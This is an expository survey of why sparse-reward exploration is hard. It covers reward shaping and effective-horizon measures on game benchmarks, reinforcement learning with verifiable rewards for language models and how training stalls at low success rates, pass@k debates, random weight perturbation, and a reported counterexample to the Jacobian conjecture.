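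### Changing the rewards but not the game

Reward shaping adds extra rewards to guide a learner towards the real one. In the potential-based form, a designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds

$$\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over a whole attempt, the potentials of the states in between cancel out. The total changes only by the potential of the last state minus that of the first, so a learner can't collect extra reward by going round in circles. If every attempt ends at the same potential, all totals change by the same amount and the best policy remains the best.

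For the full-code door, the potential could be the number of correct keys before the first wrong one. Each correct key would then earn a point immediately, and the effective horizon would fall from 3.84 to 1, but defining this potential requires already knowing the code.

Laidlaw and colleagues made 77 shaped versions of the 33 MiniGrid tasks. Each potential was the negative distance to the nearest goal, the number of open doors, the number of objects the agent had picked up, or a combination of the last two. They then checked how well each measure predicted the change in the number of steps PPO and DQN needed.

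| Measure | Correlation for PPO | Correlation for DQN |
|---|---|---|
| Effective horizon | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Planning window | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| The other three | 0 | 0 |

The other three measures don't depend on the rewards, so they always predict no change. For DQN, the planning window was clearly the better predictor. This may be because GORP uses only the total reward of an attempt. If every attempt ended at the same potential, shaping would shift all the totals equally and GORP would need as many attempts as before. DQN updates its values after single steps, so it may benefit from an early reward even when the total stays the same.

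The results of Laidlaw and colleagues seem too weak to support their conclusion that the effective horizon accurately captures the effects of shaping. Its typical error was a factor of 2.4 for PPO and 12 for DQN. Predicting no change gave typical errors of only 1.3 and 1.9, because shaping changed the number of steps by less than these factors in half of the cases. The comparison also excludes any task that a learner failed to solve in either condition, with or without shaping, so it omits the cases where shaping would matter most, in which a learner never finds the original reward but succeeds with the extra ones.

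They also started PPO from a better policy on 82 Atari and Procgen tasks, using one trained on recordings of human play or on other levels of the same game. They recalculated the effective horizon with this policy in place of random play and report that it accurately predicted the change in PPO's results. The worst-case bound, the planning window and the S × A × H bound can't reflect such a change, because none of them depends on how the learner explores.

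### Adding randomness

A program could solve any task in BRIDGE by memorising a sequence of actions. In *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (2023), Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues tested whether the results depend on this by adding sticky actions, which randomly repeat the previous action, to all 155 tasks.

In more than half of the tasks, always taking the action with the highest value under random play achieved a return at least 95% of the way from the lowest possible return to the highest. This test is more lenient than the original one because it also accepts nearly optimal policies.

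GORP doesn't work well here because it learns a fixed sequence of actions and needs to return to exactly the same state many times. Its replacement, SQIRL, trains a neural network on random attempts to predict the total reward that follows each action. If k is more than 1, it improves these predictions with k − 1 rounds of look-ahead. It then fixes its rule for choosing the first action, collects new random attempts from there, and repeats the process for the next step.

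| Method | Tasks solved, of 155 |
|---|---|
| PPO | 96 |
| DQN | 76 |
| SQIRL | 69 |
| GORP | 26 |

SQIRL solved 85% of the tasks that both PPO and DQN solved, and none of the tasks on which both failed. The number of steps it needed correlated at 0.83 with PPO's and 0.56 with DQN's, while PPO's and DQN's correlated at only 0.48 with each other. Because SQIRL explores only by random play and looks at most five steps ahead, its results suggest that PPO and DQN mostly succeed where random play provides enough information.

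SQIRL had an advantage in this comparison because Laidlaw and colleagues searched for the best settings of k and m on every task but tuned PPO and DQN only slightly. They present SQIRL as a tool for understanding the other methods rather than a practical alternative. On six full-length Atari games, it scored higher than both PPO and DQN in three and lower than both in two.

They needed a new definition of the effective horizon as well, since the original one depends on GORP. With rewards scaled so that the total is at most 1, the new version is the smallest value over k of

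$$k + \log_A\frac{1}{\Delta_k^2},$$

where $\Delta_k$ is the smallest gap between the best action and the next best in any state, after k − 1 steps of value iteration on the random policy's values. At the full-code door this gives 4, the full horizon. With a point for each right key, it gives 1 + log₁₀ 16 = 2.2, whether the points come at once or at the end.

### Guessing whole policies

The effective horizon measures how well random actions reveal the right next move, but not how many policies are good. Random weight guessing tests this more directly. It sets the weights of a neural network at random, runs the network as a policy without training, and records its score. If one network in 100 solves a task, good policies are common and guessing will find one after 100 tries on average. *Analyzing Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks with Random Weight Guessing* (2020) applies this method to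 standard benchmarks.

A random network differs from random play because it usually makes the same choice each time it sees the same state. If each network takes one preferred action in every state, half of all networks will cross the ordered chain of 100 states, which random play almost never does. On the shuffled chain, a network that chooses independently in each state is as unlikely to succeed as random play. The share of good policies therefore depends on the kind of network drawn, and a high share may mean only that the right behaviour is simple.

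Mania, Guy and Recht (2018, *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*) searched at random among linear policies, which calculate each action as a weighted sum of the observations. On a standard set of simulated walking and running tasks, their method needed no more samples than the best existing learners and at most a fifteenth of the computation used by the fastest of them. Good policies evidently exist even among very simple ones. But we can't infer how common they are, because the method improves a policy over many rounds rather than drawing a new one each time.

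Mania and colleagues also ran their method with hundreds of random seeds and found that its performance varied widely. Many studies use far fewer seeds. Laidlaw and colleagues, for example, took the median of five runs for each setting of PPO and DQN, so a few tasks near the five-million-step limit might change category in a repeat of the experiment.

### Short games and familiar benchmarks

BRIDGE is probably easier than full-length games because Laidlaw and colleagues left out every task in which all action sequences earn the same total reward. This rule excludes any game whose first reward comes after the time limit. They included *Montezuma's Revenge* only by making an exception. No reward could be reached in ten steps, and the table for 20 steps was too large, so they used 15 steps with a slightly shorter time per action.

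The 67 Atari tasks also come from only 39 of the benchmark's 57 games. Four of these games, *Breakout*, *Freeway*, *Pong* and *Atlantis*, supply 28 of the tasks in versions of different lengths, so the 155 tasks are not all independent evidence.

Whether PPO and DQN succeed can depend on how many steps a version of the game lasts. Both found optimal policies for *Breakout* with 10 and 20 steps, but neither did in the six longer versions. The bound on the effective horizon rises from 5.4 at 20 steps to about 115 at 200. In *Freeway*, both succeeded with up to 70 steps and failed at 100, but DQN succeeded again at 200.

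Part of this comes from the strict definition of success, which requires the highest possible score, so one missed point in a long game counts as a failure. Laidlaw and colleagues also compared GORP with PPO and DQN on seven Atari games with up to 30 minutes of play, this time judging them by score. GORP outscored both in two games and one of them in three more. This is encouraging for the theory, but the full games are too large for a complete table, so no one can calculate their effective horizons.

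A more basic limit is that the effective horizon doesn't account for generalisation. In the 30-step version of *Pong*, it predicts about five billion steps. GORP needed 84 million, but PPO needed only 141,000 and DQN 97,000. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that a neural network learns to hit the ball once and reuses that skill in every later round, whereas GORP has to discover the right action separately at each step. A task with a long effective horizon can therefore be easy for a network if the solution repeats itself.

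### How many of the tasks are needles?

Tian and colleagues suggested that many real problems are more like their random MDP, where many actions lead towards the reward, than like the needle problem. The BRIDGE results allow a rough check of whether many actions do lead towards the reward.

Acting on the exact values of random play always solves a pure needle problem, so the 51 tasks where this fails are not pure needles, though some may have a single best sequence that smaller rewards obscure. Of the 104 tasks where it works, PPO solved 80 within five million steps. A ten-step needle problem with nine actions has about 3.5 billion sequences, and five million steps are enough to try only 500,000 of them. Almost all of the 80 tasks must therefore provide more learning signal than a needle problem does, unless the network happened to make the right sequence likely from the start, as on the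 ordered chain.

That leaves 24 tasks, or 15% of the collection, as the main candidates for tasks where only one action sequence earns a reward. Not all of them qualify either, since DQN solved some, including the ten-step version of *Alien* in about 63,000 steps.

The results support the view that pure needle-in-a-haystack tasks are uncommon in these benchmarks, but they give much weaker support to the idea that good actions are plentiful. PPO and DQN can succeed even when very few policies are good, because rewards along the way can guide them to one. The keypad that gives a point for each right key is an example, since only one of its 10,000 codes is optimal. Counting the near-optimal actions in each state would test directly whether good actions are plentiful, and the BRIDGE tables would make this possible.

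The benchmarks are also a selective sample of problems. Game designers want players to make progress, so they usually provide frequent rewards, and researchers tend to prefer tasks on which at least some methods succeed. Problems where only one action sequence pays may well be more common outside games than among the 155 tasks.

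## Training runs of language models on problems they rarely solve

Researchers now train language models on mathematics and programming problems with a reward much like the keypad's, giving 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for any other. There are far more possible answers than at the full-code door, yet this training often works. It tends to stall when the model almost never answers correctly at the start.

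### How a checker trains a model

The method is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In MDP terms, the model is the policy, the state is the question plus the tokens written so far, and each action adds a token to the answer. Only the final result is graded, not the reasoning before it. When the answer is complete, a program compares the result with the known solution or runs the model's code on a set of tests.

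A common training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), draws several answers to the same question and compares them. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, use a simple version. If answer i earns the reward $R_i$ and the group's average reward is $\bar R$, the answer's score is

$$\hat A_i = R_i - \bar R.$$

Training makes the tokens in answers with positive scores more likely and those in answers with negative scores less likely. If one answer in a group of eight is right, it scores 7/8 and the others score −1/8. Another common version, which *LatentRevise* (2026) describes, also divides each score by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which raises the right answer's score to about 2.6.

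### Why training stalls when success is rare

Let p be the model's hit probability, which is the sum of the probabilities of all right answers:

$$p = \sum_{y\ \text{right}} \pi_\theta(y),$$

where θ stands for the model's weights. The gradient of p shows how p changes as the weights change, and by the chain rule

$$\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p.$$

The factor ∇log p measures relative change in p and needn't be small for a hard problem, but the factor p in front of it is small. Suppose a small change to the weights raises p by a tenth of its value. At p = 50%, that adds five percentage points, but at p = 1 in 10,000 it adds only a thousandth of a point. The gradient is 5,000 times smaller in the second case.

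In practice, the model doesn't receive a weak signal at every update. It usually receives none. If all eight answers in a group fail, every reward equals the average and every score is zero. Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't help, because the number above the line is still zero. At p = 1 in 10,000, the chance that a group contains at least one success is

$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^8 \approx 0.0008,$$

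so about one group in 1,250 carries a signal.

| Hit probability | Groups of eight that carry a signal |
|---|---|
| 50% | 99% |
| 10% | 57% |
| 1% | 1 in 13 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 125 |
| 0.01% | 1 in 1,250 |

A simple model shows how this shapes a whole training run. Suppose that the only adjustable weight is θ = ln(p/(1 − p)), and that training follows the exact gradient at a constant rate. Then

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = p^2(1-p)^2.$$

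Raising the success rate from 1 in 10,000 to 50% takes about 10,017 units of time. After the first 9,005 units, or 90% of that time, the rate has only reached 1 in 1,000. It looks flat for almost the entire run and then rises sharply.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a training run in which the reward stayed at exactly zero for 156 updates because the model failed every attempt. The book concludes that the model could not learn the task even in principle. That is true of the updates it received, but the model could also have failed every attempt if its probability of success was very small rather than zero.

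### Why counting texts misleads

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{5{,}000}$ possible answers of 1,000 tokens. If only one of them were right and the model chose tokens at random, training would be hopeless.

Many texts can express the same solution. If a writer can choose between two equally good wordings at each of 100 places, the solution has $2^{100}$ versions, or about $10^{30}$. The total probability of these versions can be high even if each one is extremely unlikely.

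Even $10^{30}$ right answers are a negligible share of $10^{5{,}000}$ possible answers, so the number of correct wordings can't explain the success by itself. Most of it comes from pretraining, in which the model learns to predict ordinary text and so concentrates probability on sensible continuations. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that choosing tokens uniformly at random would also produce a right answer eventually, but only after an astronomical number of tries, whereas the pretrained models they tested often needed no more than 128 or 1,024 tries.

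The hit probability also depends on training conditions, such as the length limit on answers. When *MagicBeanStalk* (2026) raised that limit from 16,000 to 64,000 tokens, the share of problems that counted as hard fell from 33.1% to 10.6% for the same model and problems.

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, prove that a poor starting model has an unavoidable cost. They define coverage as

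$$C = \max_{y} \frac{\pi^{*}(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)},$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model and $\pi^{*}$ is the best policy, taking into account a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If the best policy always gave the same single answer, C would be 1 divided by the starting model's probability of that answer. For random pressing at the full-code door, that is 10,000.

In the proof, only one hidden answer earns a reward, as in the needle problem. A program can find it only by guessing the right weights, which takes exponentially many tries in the number of weights, by drawing about C answers from the starting model, or by checking a fixed fraction of all possible answers. The theorem covers a simplified model that adjusts weights on fixed features, and the penalty limits how large C can be.

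Foster and colleagues count the answers a method draws separately from the answers it checks. In their setting, checking one answer also gives information about answers with similar features, so a method can need few checks even when C is large. It still has to draw many answers to find the ones worth checking.

They also prove that exploring token by token can take much less computation, under further assumptions about the form of the best policy. Suppose that the starting model gives the right token a probability of 1/2 at each of 20 steps. The ratio is then 2²⁰, or about a million, for the complete answer, but only 2 for each token. The extra assumptions let the method learn something about the value of an unfinished answer, which is impossible at the full-code door because there is no feedback on an unfinished code.

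### When every attempt fails

*Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026) reports that Qwen3-1.7B, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, failed all 64 attempts at 147 of 2,000 competition problems, or about 7%. The model may still be able to solve some of these problems, since a model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 53% chance of failing 64 times in a row.

Smaller samples are even less informative. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) gives the example of a problem that a model solves in 5% of attempts. The model is almost certain to succeed at least once in 256 attempts, but about two-thirds of groups of eight attempts will contain no success.

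Prakash and Buvanesh studied a task that their model never solved. The question lists the connections of a star-shaped network with ten branches, each ten nodes long, and the model has to write out the path from the centre to the end of a particular branch. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with four methods:

- Dr. GRPO, the simple group method described above.
- VinePPO, which scores each step of an answer by completing the answer several times from before and after that step and comparing the success rates.
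- Progress Rewards, which does the same but lets a different model complete the answers.
- Best-of-N training, which rewards the model for getting at least one of several answers right.

All four stayed at a success rate of zero. On an easier version with three branches of three nodes, where the model initially succeeded about 20% of the time, all four learned the task.

VinePPO and Progress Rewards should give more frequent feedback, but both need some completions to succeed. When every completion fails, each step appears to be worth zero. Prakash and Buvanesh then gave Progress Rewards a better helper, which solved about 65% of the hard graphs. This produced non-zero scores for about half the steps, but the model still failed, and its answers often turned into repeated characters or words. They suspect that the helper behaved too differently from the model being trained.

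The task is only partly like the needle problem. A model that could reliably trace branches would be right one time in ten by picking one at random. The starting model's failures therefore seem to come more from an inability to trace branches reliably than from the number of branches.

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?*, looked for useful information in groups where every answer fails. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B repeatedly on the same 1,024 problems and recorded when it first solved each one. On problems the model was about to solve, the opening part of its failed answers showed more uncertainty, with probability spread over a wider range of next tokens.

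The training method ranks failed answers by this early uncertainty and pushes the model away most strongly from the highest-ranked ones. It raised the share of problems solved within 256 attempts by 10.0 percentage points on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, and by 6.6 points on the 2025 AIME. Each year's set has 30 problems, so the model solved about three more problems from 2024 and two more from 2025.

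Chance may also explain much of the movement of problems between unsolved and solved. In one continuation of the training, with 64 attempts per problem, an average of 120 problems went from no success to at least one, while 116 went the other way. A problem with a steady 1% success rate would often switch between the two groups without any learning.

### Easier problems, partial solutions and graded checks

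Prakash and Buvanesh eventually got their model to solve the hard graphs by changing only the training data. Half of the new training set consisted of graphs with five branches of five nodes, which the model could sometimes solve. What it learned from them also worked on the larger graphs. Their "better helper" had shown the same effect after training only on these smaller graphs.

Using even easier graphs did not help. With graphs that had only two branches, the model learned to explore two branches and then answer. With branches of only two nodes, it learned to look up the answer directly and never learned to backtrack. In both cases the training reward levelled off at about 0.5, because the model solved the easy half of the problems and none of the hard half. Mixing all three easier kinds with the hard graphs did work, so one doesn't necessarily need to know in advance which kind is useful.

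These results come from one small model and one artificial task, but Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, found a similar pattern in programming problems based on *Manufactoria*, a puzzle game about sorting robots by the coloured tape they carry. They invented a new programming language for the game so that no model could have seen solutions in pretraining. In the family of problems they studied most closely, a program has to recognise tapes containing a particular sequence of colours. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the 100 test problems, with 128 attempts at each.

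Training made no progress when only fully correct programs earned a reward. Sun and colleagues then rewarded each program for the share of tests it passed. This reward rose at first but levelled off after about 100 updates, with fewer than 1% of programs fully correct. The model could evidently pass more tests without finding the general solution.

Sun and colleagues trained with the graded check first and then switched to the all-or-nothing reward. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more updates, then rose sharply, and the trained model eventually solved all the test problems. The researchers call the sudden rise "grokking" and attribute it to the language model discovering the key strategy. The simple model above produces the same shape without any sudden discovery, because a success rate that starts very low grows slowly and then quickly. The curve alone therefore can't show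 which explanation is right.

The graded check did not work on a harder family of *Manufactoria* problems. The share of tests passed rose slightly, then levelled off, and the model never wrote a fully correct program.

Sun and colleagues also tried easier problems in place of the graded check. After some basic training, the model practised one of two families of intermediate problems, which were similar in difficulty. Practice at matching patterns of colours led to near-complete success on the target problems, but treating the colours as binary numbers did not. An easier problem has to teach something that the harder one requires, and this can't be judged from the model's success rate on the easier problem.

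Giving the model part of a solution raises its chance of success more directly. Suppose a solution has ten steps and the model gets each one right 40% of the time, given that the earlier steps are right. It will then solve the whole problem about once in 10,000 attempts. If the trainer supplies the first three steps, the model will succeed about once in 600. A game-playing program can similarly start from a late point in a recorded demonstration.

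| Steps supplied | Hit probability | Groups of eight that carry a signal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 1,200 |
| 5 | about 1 in 100 | about 1 in 13 |
| 8 | 16% | 75% |
| 9 | 40% | 98% |

A trainer can give the model the first steps of a worked solution and supply fewer as the model improves. This requires a worked solution, and learning to finish one solution has to help the model start others. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) cites work by Amani, Lotfi and colleagues that adjusts how much worked reasoning it reveals during training. *Unlocking the Unsolvable* reports that guidance from a teacher turned problems with no successful attempts into a rich source of learning signal.

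### New solutions or more frequent ones

If training can only reinforce answers that the model already produces, it might never teach the model anything new. Researchers test this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is right. For a single problem with hit probability p, the expected value is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

Training can raise a model's average success rate on a single attempt while lowering its chance of solving a problem in many attempts. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 1% of the time, and training raises the rate to 60% on one problem and lowers it to zero on the other. Average pass@1 rises from 1% to 30%, but average pass@256, the chance that at least one of 256 attempts succeeds, falls from 92% to 50%.

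Yue and colleagues compared several pretrained models with versions of the same models after reinforcement learning, using mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained versions did better with one attempt per problem, but the pretrained models overtook them as the number of attempts, k, grew. On the mathematics benchmark Minerva, a pretrained model with 32 billion parameters was about nine percentage points ahead at k = 128. In a separate experiment, training raised pass@1 on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell.

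The starting models could have guessed some correct final answers after faulty reasoning. Yue and colleagues checked for this by hand on the hardest problems that each model had solved in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. The starting model had at least one sound chain of reasoning for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Guessing is less of a concern with programming problems, since a wrong program is very unlikely to pass every test.

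*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports that after a short training run, a model solved 29 GSM8K problems that it had got wrong before training when it always chose the likeliest token. With random sampling, the starting model could solve each of the 29 at least once in 64 attempts, and its average success rate per attempt was 23.5%. Because the starting model already solved these problems fairly often, the result provides little evidence about what training does at the edge of a model's ability.

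Sun and colleagues' *Manufactoria* result is the strongest evidence on the other side, because the model went from solving none of the problems in 128 attempts each to solving all of them. They also trained a model to write simulations of bouncing balls, on problems with one complication each, such as a rotating container. After training, it solved 60–70% of problems that combined two complications, up from almost none. It still solved almost none of the problems that needed a qualitatively different kind of solution.

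In a more practical example, *AuXSpec* (2026) trains a model with 27 billion parameters to turn descriptions of programs into formal specifications. With 256 attempts per problem, the model solved 85.7% of the test problems before reinforcement learning and 96.3% after it. The trained model solved 33 problems that the starting model had failed, and failed one that the starting model had solved. However, the gap was 13.0 percentage points at 128 attempts and 10.6 at 256, so the starting model might have come closer with more attempts.

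In a run with a trillion-parameter model, *Ring-Zero* (2026) found evidence for both views at different stages of training. Pass@1024 rose early and then levelled off, while pass@1 continued to climb. The paper concludes that training first uncovers abilities that were dormant after pretraining and then makes the model use them more reliably. It also calls pretrained knowledge a rigid upper bound, but a plateau in one run is weak evidence for such a strict limit.

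The disagreement depends partly on what counts as new. A language model normally gives every possible text a nonzero probability, so in the strictest sense training can never create a new answer. But a model with a 1 in 10,000 chance of solving a problem on each attempt has only a 2.5% chance of solving it in 256 attempts. If training raises the chance per attempt to 50%, the problem will usually count as newly solved under pass@256, and it is newly solved in practice for anyone using the model.

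The choice of problems also explains much of the conflict. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) controlled both the pretraining data and the problems used in later training. Reinforcement learning raised pass@128 only when the pretraining data had little coverage of the task and the training problems were at the edge of the model's ability. Pretraining data covers standard mathematics and programming benchmarks well, which fits the results of Yue and colleagues. *Manufactoria* was new to the model, and the graded check brought the model to the point where some attempts succeeded.

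### Good solutions near pretrained weights

A different way to test how much pretraining helps is to change a model's weights at random. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, add a small random number to every weight and measure how often the changed model does better on a task. For a required improvement of m, they define the solution density as

$$\delta(m) = P\left[s(\theta+\epsilon) \ge s(\theta)+m\right],$$

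where s is the score and ε is the random change. This is the hit probability of a random guess in the space of weights. It resembles the random weight guessing used on standard control benchmarks, except that the guesses stay close to a pretrained model.

In the Qwen2.5 family, the density of good solutions rose steadily with model size from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. Gan and Isola describe good solutions as rare around small and untrained models, while large pretrained models are surrounded by a "thicket" of them. Most of these solutions improve performance on one task but worsen it on others.

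The training method RandOpt makes thousands of randomly changed copies of a model, keeps the 50 or so that score best on a small training set, and chooses each answer by a vote among them. In most tests with models of up to 8 billion parameters, it matched or beat PPO and GRPO with the same amount of training computation. On the arithmetic puzzle Countdown, 2,000 copies of a 7-billion-parameter model reached 70% accuracy after 3.2 minutes on 200 processors. RandOpt did not improve a 0.1-billion-parameter model, and an untrained model's accuracy stayed near zero.

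Voting accounts for a good part of RandOpt's improvement. RandOpt did much worse with only the best copy, and PPO and GRPO also improved when they could vote over 50 answers. Some of the improvement was also superficial. On GSM8K, a 3-billion-parameter model reached 86.7% accuracy. Of that, 19.0 percentage points came from problems it had already solved but answered in the wrong format, and 12.3 points from problems it had previously got wrong.

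*On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) repeated the search on 18 models. In each search, the researchers scored 300 changed models, then scored only 20 of them again. On GSM8K, an average of 20% of the rescored models were "experts", so this figure is not the share of all random changes that help. The experts also solved the problems that models newly solve after ordinary training, which suggests that the two methods find similar improvements.

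Density in this sense concerns average benchmark scores, so a model can become an expert by answering moderately difficult questions more reliably, without solving any question it almost never got right before. Gan and Isola leave open how far random changes can take a model beyond its existing abilities. Their gains levelled off with larger models and more guesses, and they suggest that going further might again mean searching for rare solutions.

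### A counterexample that blind search would probably miss

A July 2026 discovery about the Jacobian conjecture shows how much the right guidance can narrow a search. The conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which take several numbers and return equally many, each given by a polynomial in the inputs. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches or shrinks space near each point. The conjecture was that if this determinant is the same non-zero constant everywhere, the map has an inverse, so no two inputs give the same output.

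According to Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found a counterexample using the company's model Fable 5. It is the map that sends (x, y, z) to the three numbers

$$\begin{aligned}
&(1+xy)^3z + y^2(1+xy)(4+3xy),\\
&y + 3x(1+xy)^2z + 3xy^2(4+3xy),\\
&2x - 3x^2y - x^3z.
\end{aligned}$$

The mathematician Terence Tao explains the example in his blog post *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map sends the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone can check this with a short calculation. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz also verified it with the proof checker Isabelle in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026).

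Finding the map is much harder. A polynomial of degree seven in three variables has 120 coefficients, so a map made of three has 360. Its determinant can have degree 18, which gives 1,330 coefficients. All but the constant one must be zero, which gives 1,329 conditions (the post prints 1,299). Tao therefore considers it highly unlikely that brute force would find such a map. Even if every coefficient were a whole number from −12 to 12, a range that includes this example, there would be 25³⁶⁰ maps to try, or about $10^{503}$.

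This count somewhat exaggerates the difficulty, because simple changes of variables turn one counterexample into many others. Mathematical structure reduces the difficulty further. Tao starts from the fact that a linear polynomial times a quadratic one gives a cubic. A typical cubic has three linear factors, so three different pairs of linear and quadratic factors multiply to give it. A suitable condition on the factors makes this multiplication map reversible near every point. The last step is to choose a three-dimensional slice of the space of cubics. Apart from symmetries, there are only three kinds of slice, and one of them gives the counterexample.

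Someone who already had this construction would have three cases to check. But mathematicians worked out the geometric explanation after the discovery, so it doesn't show how Fable found the map. People also guided the search from the start. Ramos and colleagues note that the announcement credits the mathematician Akhil Mathew with prompting the question.
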